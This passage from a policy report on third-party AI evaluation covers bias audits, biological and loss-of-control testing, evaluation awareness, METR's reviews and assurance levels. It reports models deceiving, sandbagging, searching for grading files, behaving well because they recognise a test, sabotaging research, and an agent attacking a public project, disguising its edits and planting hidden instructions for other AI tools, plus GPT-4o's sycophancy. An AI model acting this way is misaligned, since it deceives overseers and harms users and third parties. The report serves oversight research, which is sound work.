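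Choosing which cases to test is harder still. Most bias audits look at serious decisions such as hiring and child protection, because laws and earlier research focus on them. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) takes a wider sample, systematically covering everyday activities that people might give to an AI agent and looking for disparities in each. It then examines whether the kind of activity and the size of the disparity match what people consider most important. An evaluator who ranks results only by impact ratio assumes that they do, but a small, constant stereotype in ordinary conversation might bother the people it describes more than a large gap in a trivial task.

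The version of the model tested also matters. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that alignment, the training that fits a model's behaviour to human wishes, increases the effect of these traits in hiring. A bias evaluator who used a cyber evaluator's version, with its safeguards lowered, could miss a bias that this training had made worse.

### Who should do the work

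New York requires a bias auditor to be independent but hardly mentions competence. Under its rule, the auditor must be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" and have no stake in the tool, the vendor or the employer. The rule requires no exam, qualification or experience, and California won't test the competence of the auditors on its register either.

Statisticians are the obvious candidates for this work, since most of the errors described above are statistical. Good statisticians would ask which jobs the data came from before calculating anything, and would report how much the missing records could change the result. They would also choose the groups and comparisons in advance. Otherwise an auditor, who usually depends on the client for the next contract, can try several data sets and publish the most flattering result.

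A statistician may not know that bias is judged one job at a time under American law, or what makes a job requirement defensible. An employment or civil rights lawyer would know both, and would also notice that New York's calculation leaves out age, disability and pregnancy.

People from the affected groups can identify harms that the data doesn't record. For example, an applicant whose disability makes a timed online game impossible may give up before the tool produces a score, so the auditor has no rejection to count. Help from these groups is even more useful in testing a chatbot, because no law lists the decisions to test.

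Somebody on the team also has to understand how the employer hires. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules don't settle whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) studies the wider process, following candidates through several stages of recruitment at a public employment agency. A manager can still make unfair decisions using a fair tool's results, and later stages sometimes correct for a tool's bias.

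Practising auditors have found the legal minimum too narrow. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks of governance and risk assessment to the impact ratios. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to automate the New York audits at their firm, Eticas. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes the problems they had with the data, the choice of groups and the measures.

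A regulator or standards body that outsources bias tests should hire a team led by a statistician, with an employment lawyer who approves the comparisons before anyone sees the results. It should pay representatives of affected groups directly and let them help choose the test cases, because a contractor that recruited them could pick people who would demand less.

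## Tests for catastrophic risk

Evaluators of catastrophic risk test for precursors to harm, such as knowledge that would help someone grow a pathogen or a tendency to lie to a supervisor. They cannot count actual cases, as a bias auditor can count employers' past decisions, because no AI system has yet caused mass casualties or permanently escaped human control. They therefore have to argue from the test results to a conclusion about the harm itself.

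The need for that argument makes the work hard to delegate. A client can specify a test in a contract, but two competent evaluators with the same results may disagree about what they imply. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, contains eight numbered claims. One is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, and a test can provide direct evidence for that. Another is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen, which no test can establish.

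### Help with biological weapons

Evaluators of biological risk want to know how much a model adds to what a person could already do. The cheapest method is a knowledge test. Specialists write questions about practical laboratory problems, preferably ones whose answers are hard to find online, and compare the model's score with those of working scientists. They can repeat the test on every new model within hours. They also have to keep the questions private, partly because some could help an attacker.

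A high score doesn't show that a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or manage the practical work. An uplift trial tests this more directly. Evaluators randomly assign volunteers to two groups and set everyone the same harmless task. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model. Scorers mark the results without knowing which group each volunteer was in. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates.

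Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 4 of 20 volunteers succeed without the model and 8 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +48 percentage points, so the model may have helped a great deal or not at all. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 8 to 32 points. A trial of that size can take months, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

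Volunteers also differ from attackers, who may have more time, money and motivation. A trial with beginners gives little evidence of whether a model could help an expert create something new, and experts are too scarce for large trials. Anthropic treats novel chemical and biological weapons as a separate category with its own threshold.

If a model can help, the safety argument has to rely on the filters that stop it from doing so. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report from a security specialist's point of view, notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon. It did so after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. A virologist who tested only whether the classifier recognised dangerous questions could easily have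 missed the gap too. A software engineer also has to check that the classifier covers the traffic it is meant to cover.

### Loss of control

METR sorts its evidence on loss of control into means, motive and opportunity. Means are what a model could do if it tried. Besides the timed software tasks described earlier, METR (2026) cites MirrorCode, a test in which a model must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. In June 2026, models could complete versions that would take a person weeks. METR also uses eight open-ended challenges, which range from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

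METR also counts "noteworthy absences of evidence". If models could already do a certain kind of work unaided, somebody would probably have reported it. This inference is reasonable for a model with millions of users, but much weaker for one that only its developer's staff have used.

Motive is harder to test. Apollo Research puts a model in a situation where honesty would get in the way of a goal and checks whether it lies, hides what it has done or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 deceived strategically more than any model Apollo had studied before May 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed low rates of covert deception in March 2026.

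Evaluators have to test a model's ability to sabotage a research project separately from its willingness. They measure ability by telling the model to try, and willingness by giving it an ordinary task in which sabotage is possible. By February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had near-perfect scores on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research and beat the human baselines. The developer of a model that capable can no longer argue that it is safe because it is unable to sabotage research, and has to show that the model wouldn't choose to or that somebody would catch it.

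A model's opportunity to cause serious harm depends on whether somebody would catch it, and that depends more on the company than on the model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to analyse whether a developer's internal agents could get away with such harm.

### What 300 clean runs can rule out

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 chances to misbehave and it never does. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

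(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all 300 runs of a test, the evaluator can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. The evaluator cannot rule out a rate of one in 200 at that confidence level, because a model with that rate would have a 22% chance of passing every run.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses at that rate |
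|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A million uses is not many for a popular model, and a single failure could cause a catastrophe. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168, so three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. If reviewers miss half of them, the bound for 300 clean runs doubles to about 2%. Anthropic's experience suggests this matters. The company first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases where the model had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. The company then widened the search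 to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Four cases in 481 million transcripts, or less than one in 100 million, would be misleading as a failure rate for the model. All four happened in evaluations built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. In most of the other transcripts, the model had no comparable opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs in AISI's cyber tests, where internet access was deliberate. These figures cover different models and actions of different severity, but they show how much a rate depends on which situations an evaluator counts.

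Failures also differ in how much harm they do. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke) reports that the costliest 1% of 25,400 coding-agent sessions at Apollo accounted for 20% of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes. The two statistical curves that fit the data best give very different forecasts for the costliest session in a sample 10,000 times as large, typically about $10,000 under one and $760,000 under the other. Evaluators of catastrophic risk need to know about these most extreme failures, for which there is no data.

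Evaluators can partly get around this by building situations that make failure more likely. A test that provokes sabotage in one run out of ten can show how it happens and whether the monitoring catches it, but not how often sabotage would happen in ordinary use.

### Models that recognise a test

Even many clean runs prove little if the model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research has reported that the rate at which models show such awareness rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Some models searched for the files that would grade them. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, also describes experiments in which removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. So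 models that recognise a test tend to look safer than they are.

If a model recognised 20.6% of 300 tests and always behaved well in those, about 238 informative runs would remain, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to 1.3%. This is the optimistic case, because a model may be most likely to recognise the tests that offer an unusually tempting chance to misbehave, which are the ones the evaluator cares about most.

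Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that evaluators should use game theory to account for models that understand their situation and reason strategically. Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. For example, if an evaluator initially sees a 5% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and a model without such aims always passes, then a pass lowers that chance to about 1% if a dangerous model would pass 20% of the time. If a dangerous model would recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 4.5%.

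The incident in AISI's cyber tests has already led to such a dispute. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. A regulator could get a careful report from either, but the two reports would give different reasons for reassurance.

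Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have deeper access to models, including their internal workings, so that they rely less on a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that policymakers also protect evaluators' ability to read a model's reasoning, because much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading it. Both proposals would help, but an evaluator could still fail to notice when a model recognises a test and doesn't mention it.

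### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside evaluator can examine the developer's argument instead of running every test itself. METR did this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and published four more reviews in 2026.

| Review | Subject | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, partly because of weeks of public use without a major incident |
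| May | Automation of research, February report | Very low | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| October | Misalignment, August report | Low | Best guess was to agree, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November | Automation of research, August report | Low | Agreed, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

METR agreed with the rating every time, but in the first three reviews its reasons were often not the ones a developer would most like to rely on. This was clearest in the May review. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how well the model could do their work, and METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the original report's conclusion if it had only that report to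 go on. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research.

Some of that evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. The March conclusion in METR (2026) also relied on weeks of uneventful public use. An evaluator can't use such evidence if they have to report before release or if the model will stay inside the company.

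The October review covers the question closest to loss of control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but the company's review of it changed no conclusions.

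Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

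This was a useful result from a fairly small piece of work, and someone with only the public version could not have reached all of it. It also means the rating could soon be out of date. If limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, that reason weakens with each stronger model, and Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that abilities change suddenly with scale. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had by then become so easy that they no longer separated one model from the next.

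More access might not have made the reviewers more certain. METR had far more access for the November review, described earlier, and still found much of the evidence hard to interpret.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's reviews of Anthropic each start from a document that the company wrote. In early 2026 METR tried a different procedure with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed the companies instead of individual releases. The assessment covered the period from February 16 to March 16 and went through several steps:

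1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about their abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR tested the models and combined the results with public research and the findings of a recent exercise in which an embedded team had looked for weaknesses at Anthropic.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
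4. Each company decided which of its private information METR could publish.
5. METR wrote a public report on all four, which the companies had no right to approve.

In the public report, METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

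Assessing whole companies has the advantage of covering powerful models that the public may never see. It also takes into account how means, motive and opportunity depend on each other, since a capable model is less dangerous in a company that watches it closely. But "plausibly" expresses a judgement, not a measured probability. The companies could also withdraw silently during most of the process, and the report avoids prominent comparisons between them, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide which of the four needed attention most urgently.

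### Whether testing the final model comes too late

As described earlier, Apollo Research argued for embedded assessors on the grounds that an unreleased model can already do harm inside the company. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) adds a different argument, that evidence of scheming may disappear before training ends.

Apollo expects a scheming model to escape detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and evaluators can't understand its reasoning. Early in training, a model that is just starting to game the process will probably write out some of its reasoning and make visible mistakes. Further training then corrects the mistakes and favours shorter, more innocent-sounding reasoning. The developer may also see something alarming and train it away without removing the cause. An evaluator who receives only the final version might therefore find nothing wrong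 with it.

Apollo therefore proposes that outsiders examine the training run at increasing depth. They could test intermediate versions of the model, inspect the data and rewards that shaped it, or review the developer's records of what went wrong and how the developer responded. The developer could test the intermediate versions itself using the evaluator's questions, which Apollo thinks could begin right away. None of this need delay a release, since it can happen during training.

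There is still little evidence for the central claim. The longer version of *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* gives a probability of a little over half that scheming would be detectable during training and much harder to detect afterwards. It offers as a possible early sign that GPT-5.6 wrote less often than GPT-5.5 about being tested in one set of Apollo's tests, perhaps because GPT-5.6 recognised the tests too easily to need to say so. But the drop could also mean that it recognised fewer tests.

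A model's training history matters when a final test can't reliably reveal a fault, such as a hidden loyalty that someone trained into the model. The training data would probably contain traces of it. One objection is that only the finished model can hurt the public, so its history doesn't matter. Apollo accepts this for faults that are easy to find in the final version. If an early version used slurs and the released one doesn't, nobody needs to investigate the training run.

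Developers' stronger objection is about secrecy. An evaluator who learns how a company trains its models can't unlearn it, and a few sentences may be enough to help a competitor. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or small slices of data. It also concedes that nobody has yet seen a true schemer emerge, so it isn't clear what an evaluator should look for even with perfect access. Developers want to see good methods before they grant access, but evaluators need that access to develop them.

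Apollo plans to carry out these assessments, so it has an interest in the demand for them. But the idea isn't only Apollo's, since AISI had earlier described testing at intervals across a model's life, for example when it passes the previous best during training, when it gains new tools, or when outside research makes it more capable. A small trial on an old training run would be a cheap way to test Apollo's claim that warning signs appear and then fade.

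### What "pass" could mean

Loss of control has no agreed numerical threshold like the 0.8 impact ratio for hiring tools. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. A contract that asks an evaluator to "pass" a model could therefore mean several things.

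Passing a test for catastrophic risk could mean that the model stays below a threshold, or that it is no worse than earlier models. Currently, the developer usually sets the threshold and can change it, as Anthropic did in its August report for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Apollo used the second standard for GPT-5.6 Sol, finding no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison. Comparison with earlier models is easier to test, but small increases compound. If each of ten successive models were 20% riskier than the one before, the last would be about six times as risky as the model that preceded all ten.

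A pass could instead mean that the evaluator believes the risk is low, or that the developer's argument proves it is. Anthropic's February report on automated research would have passed the first standard and failed the second, because METR accepted its conclusion but not its argument. A regulator deciding whether to allow the model would care most about the conclusion, while one deciding whether to trust Anthropic to assess its next model would care more about the argument.

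Cotra thinks the talk of verifying and auditing is premature. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the risk and the investigators. This would probably advance the science more than a series of certificates. A regulator would still need to decide what to do about a model that a company wants to release next week, but could ask the investigators for a provisional judgement that lapses on a set date or at a set level of ability.

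The contract should also let the evaluator refuse to give a verdict. In February 2026, Apollo examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give any formal assessment. If a standards body accepts only "pass" or "fail", an evaluator in that position has to choose between claiming more than it knows and losing the job.

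## Combining specialist results into one judgement

When the specialists have finished, somebody has to turn their findings into a single decision about the model. The cyber evaluator might have found that the model broke into a test network in nine runs out of ten. The bias evaluator might have calculated an impact ratio of 0.75, and a third evaluator might think the model is unlikely to escape human control.

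These findings are not measured on a common scale. A high success rate at hacking is bad, a high impact ratio is usually good, and an opinion has no unit. The evaluators may also have tested different versions of the model. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that even two reports on the same ability can be hard to compare, because evaluators design and analyse their studies differently.

### Four ways to decide

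The body that commissioned the tests can choose among several rules, and each puts the decision in different hands:

| Rule | How it works | Who holds the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Any specialist can block the release | Each specialist, so in practice the strictest one |
| Weighted score | Somebody converts the results to points and averages them | Whoever sets the weights |
| Minimum thresholds | The model must meet a fixed standard in every domain | Whoever sets the standards |
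| Safety argument | A lead evaluator assembles the evidence into a case for or against release | The lead evaluator, or the official who accepts or rejects the case |

Giving each specialist a veto avoids the need for a common scale, because each judges only one kind of harm. The nearest existing example is the European notified body, which can refuse to certify a system. A veto makes sense for harms so severe that no benefit elsewhere could make up for them. But it encourages too much caution, because specialists will be blamed for passing a dangerous model, while few people will hear about a useful one they stopped by mistake.

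With a weighted score, good results can cancel out a dangerous one. A model that scores 95 out of 100 in four domains and 30 in biology averages 82, which beats a model that scores 80 in all five. Raising the weight of biology from 20% to 24% would reverse the ranking, and no experiment can show which weight is right. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) found that existing safety training methods generally made real models safer overall but left them unsafe in specific categories.

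Minimum thresholds prevent this kind of trade. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a working version in which an assessor rates each stage of a system's life from 1 to 4, and the lowest rating becomes the overall rating. If the assessor lacks the access needed to rate any part of a stage, that stage gets a 1, and so does the whole system, so a developer gains nothing by withholding unfavourable evidence. However, a threshold is only useful if the measurement it applies to is reliable. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how it scored cheating, so that choice alone would have determined whether the model passed a 40-hour threshold.

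In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh numbers against opinions before updating GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update, which turned out to flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. None of the tests required for release measured this behaviour, known as sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns like those testers' block a launch even when the numbers look good. Anyone who commissions several specialists should decide before the results come in how to weigh expert opinions against numbers, because numbers are much easier to defend in a meeting.

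### How the errors add up

Suppose five specialists each test one domain. In each domain the model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the specialist misses 20% of such flaws. The chance of a missed flaw in any one domain is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. The chance of at least one missed flaw across all five is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If there is also a 5% chance of a flaw outside every specialist's domain, the figure rises to about 14% (1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.95). That 5% would remain even if all five specialists were perfect.

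Specialists can also wrongly fail a safe model. If five specialists each do this 5% of the time, their errors are independent, and any one of them can block a model, they will block 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of safe models.

Requiring two specialists to object would cut these false alarms to about 2% of safe models. But a model with a serious flaw in one domain would then get through about 85% of the time, compared with 16% under a single veto. Majority voting works when everyone judges the same question, but here each specialist judges a different one, so the other four aren't looking for that flaw.

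A regulator will mostly want to know how far to trust a full set of passes. On these figures, a model's chance of having a serious flaw in at least one of the five domains is 41% before testing and about 11% after five passes. The 9.6% figure is slightly lower because it covers all models, including those that another specialist stopped.

All the figures are invented, and they assume that flaws in different domains are independent of each other, as are the specialists' mistakes. In practice, a developer that rushed its safety work would probably leave several flaws, and a short deadline would affect every specialist. Missed flaws would then be concentrated in fewer models, with more in each.

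### When a second evaluator has the same blind spot

Hiring a second evaluator for each domain looks like an easy way to catch more flaws. If two evaluators each miss 20% and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that they share a blind spot, perhaps because they use the same public benchmark or the same AI model to read transcripts. When they do, they miss the same flaws and the second evaluator adds nothing:

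0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%

In the five-domain example, the second evaluators would reduce the chance of a missed flaw from 9.6% to 5.9%. If there were no shared blind spots, they would reduce it to 2%. If any one of the ten evaluators could block a release, they could also stop up to 40% of safe models.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents that audit other AI agents. They calculate that if the correlation between auditors' misses is 0.5, no number of auditors is worth more than two independent ones. Their paper presents a mathematical model, but it draws on experiments. In one, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent judges, although they were scoring text, not auditing. In a much older experiment, 27 programs written independently to one specification failed on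 the same inputs far more often than chance predicts, because some inputs were hard for everybody.

Human evaluators who work in similar ways probably miss the same hard-to-find flaws. A client paying for a second opinion should therefore look for an evaluator with different methods, tools and data, who may be more useful than several who share the same approach.

### Harms and fixes that cross domains

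Some flaws may not fit within any one specialist's domain. For example, during AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a public software project, edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, and tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools to carry out. A cyber specialist might record this as a failed attack, and a specialist in scheming would probably never have run the test. AISI analysed the incident as both a security problem and an alignment problem, and in October it published a separate investigation of the alignment failures.

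A fix in one domain can also make another worse. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared 32 models, each modified to reduce one risk, with the originals on other risks to safety, fairness and privacy. Another risk changed significantly in 128 of 166 comparisons, and it got worse in 83 of those 128. In the clearest case, a version of the Mistral model was trained to forget harmful knowledge, and its agreement with stereotypes rose by 156% relative to the original, while its leaks of private email addresses rose by 60%. A privacy test that simply asked for personal information found no change. The leaks showed up only when the researchers used prompts designed to extract the addresses.

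These models were small, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The side effects were often good. In the controlled part of the study, safety fixes reduced other risks 17 times and increased them nine times. But the same fix could have opposite effects on different models, so a developer cannot safely predict from the method how a fix will affect other risks.

Larger models have a related problem. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested four models, and versions of them with refusals disabled, on harmless questions that sound risky. Safety training generally made answers less useful in the five other languages tested than in English, and in many cases also protected speakers of those languages less. An evaluator who checked the safety training only in English would have missed both effects, and an audit of hiring ratios would not have tested for them.

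When a developer changes a model to fix a problem the biology specialist found, the bias specialist's report still describes the earlier version. Somebody has to notice this and order a new bias test.

### The lead evaluator and the safety case

Brundage and colleagues give the job of combining specialist results to a lead auditor, who coordinates the specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. Even if the company hires its security testers separately, the lead should see their findings and look for gaps between ordinary security and attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data. Brundage and colleagues describe the danger as "safe components, unsafe assembly". For example, a model may refuse harmful requests in a chat window and still do harm once a company connects it to tools and lets it work unsupervised for hours.

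A lead can also be one in name only, while a subcontractor does the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that leads sign their findings, a requirement that improved results in financial auditing. Publishing each specialist's own summary beside the lead's conclusion would also help, because readers could see whether the lead had softened anything.

The lead can combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain a case from the start of development until the system is retired. The lead starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A hacking rate and an impact ratio can then support different claims without being converted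 into points on a common scale. The case also makes assumptions visible, such as reliance on a filter that blocks questions about pathogens.

For example, in its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model with bad aims would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm covertly. It then used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined the argument, each for about a day a week over three months.

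The reviewers praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit, but doubted that severe harm requires such stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. The CrowdStrike example seriously weakens DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. It weakens the rest of the case less, because the rest concerns deliberate and covert action. Knight Capital is a poorer example because its loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm.

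They also found that DeepMind's three risk categories left out combinations, such as a person misusing a scheming model. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. A lead evaluator would have to settle that first, because the answer determines how much evidence the case needs.

Developers usually write their own safety cases, and a developer that wants to release a model may not look hard for reasons not to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast. A regulator could combine them with other methods by giving the biology and cyber specialists a veto, setting a minimum standard for bias, and requiring a safety case from the lead to cover the interactions between domains.

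### How much a verdict can bear

A lead also has to tell readers how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What could still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal information | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
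| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper model access, internal documents, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed major training runs | Collusion, sabotaged monitoring or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
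| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company is complying, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

AALs differ from Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which cover only access. An AAL describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. A careless reader could easily mistake a higher AAL for a better safety grade.

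Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected that, depending on investment, AAL-2 would become achievable by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. For now, the scale mostly separates limited audits from moderate ones. Some engagements don't fit neatly into any level. Apollo spent four months inside OpenAI, which is long enough for AAL-2, but it says OpenAI limited its access.

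Any scale that rises with access can be criticised because deeper access is not always what helps an audit most. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit while varying the auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring a gap between two groups, but access was decisive in catching a developer who had substituted the model's answer to a different input. These two simulations used small models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a large one. Still, a bias auditor with full access and too few cases could learn less than one with ordinary access and many cases. The AALs also take account of time, documents and interviews, so part of this criticism does not apply to them.

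In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) call the AALs' scope the broadest they know of, but object that auditors would not test whether staff understand what they are building. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Interviews are an important source of evidence from AAL-2 upwards, and they will reveal less if employees no longer understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral exam in which a team explains part of its work without help from AI. A team that fails would have to pause that work until it can show that it understands it.

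A single level can also hide differences between domains, since an audit might reach AAL-2 for cybersecurity but only AAL-1 for bias. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence by its weakest aspect. The lead could similarly state a level for each domain and claim no more than the lowest for the whole audit.

### When a result expires

Evaluators test one version of a model in one configuration, and developers keep changing both. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. An AAL-1 audit of each would have cost $1.5 million to $3 million at the rates above. A new version came out roughly every ten weeks, so some audits might have finished after the version they tested had been replaced.

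Smaller changes also matter, such as when a company keeps the same model but relaxes a filter, adds a tool or sends some users' questions to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI reduced much of the problem overnight by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. A similar edit could also make a model's behaviour worse.

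OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. An evaluator therefore has to test the model with all the changes combined, not just each change separately.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse or drop to a lower level when any of those conditions changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas such as company governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically and continuously. At AAL-2, auditors would also check that the model on sale is the one they tested. But nobody has agreed how large a change must be before it requires a new audit.

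A lead evaluator could start by recording which parts of the system each result depends on. A new tool would invalidate the cyber and loss-of-control results, a new filter would invalidate the biological result, and a new system prompt would invalidate the bias result. Further training should invalidate all of them, given the side effects that Meng and colleagues found.

Safety cases also need a rule for when they stop being valid. DeepMind's case depended on Gemini lacking abilities that DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve, since a model that understands its situation is also a more useful product. The reviewers recommended that such a case specify what behaviour would make it invalid. The developer will usually know about a change first, so its contract with the lead should require advance notice of changes and let the lead decide which results are no longer valid.

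## How accreditation checks an evaluator's competence

A lead evaluator who combines specialists' reports has to trust that each specialist was competent, and clients have little way of checking. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says clients can read impressive LinkedIn profiles but can't tell whether those people have ever done the work. Brown would build accreditation before any other missing infrastructure. Brown sells audits and Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, so both would gain from a formal market, but buyers in other fields have long had the same trouble judging the competence of laboratories and inspectors.

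### From application to suspension

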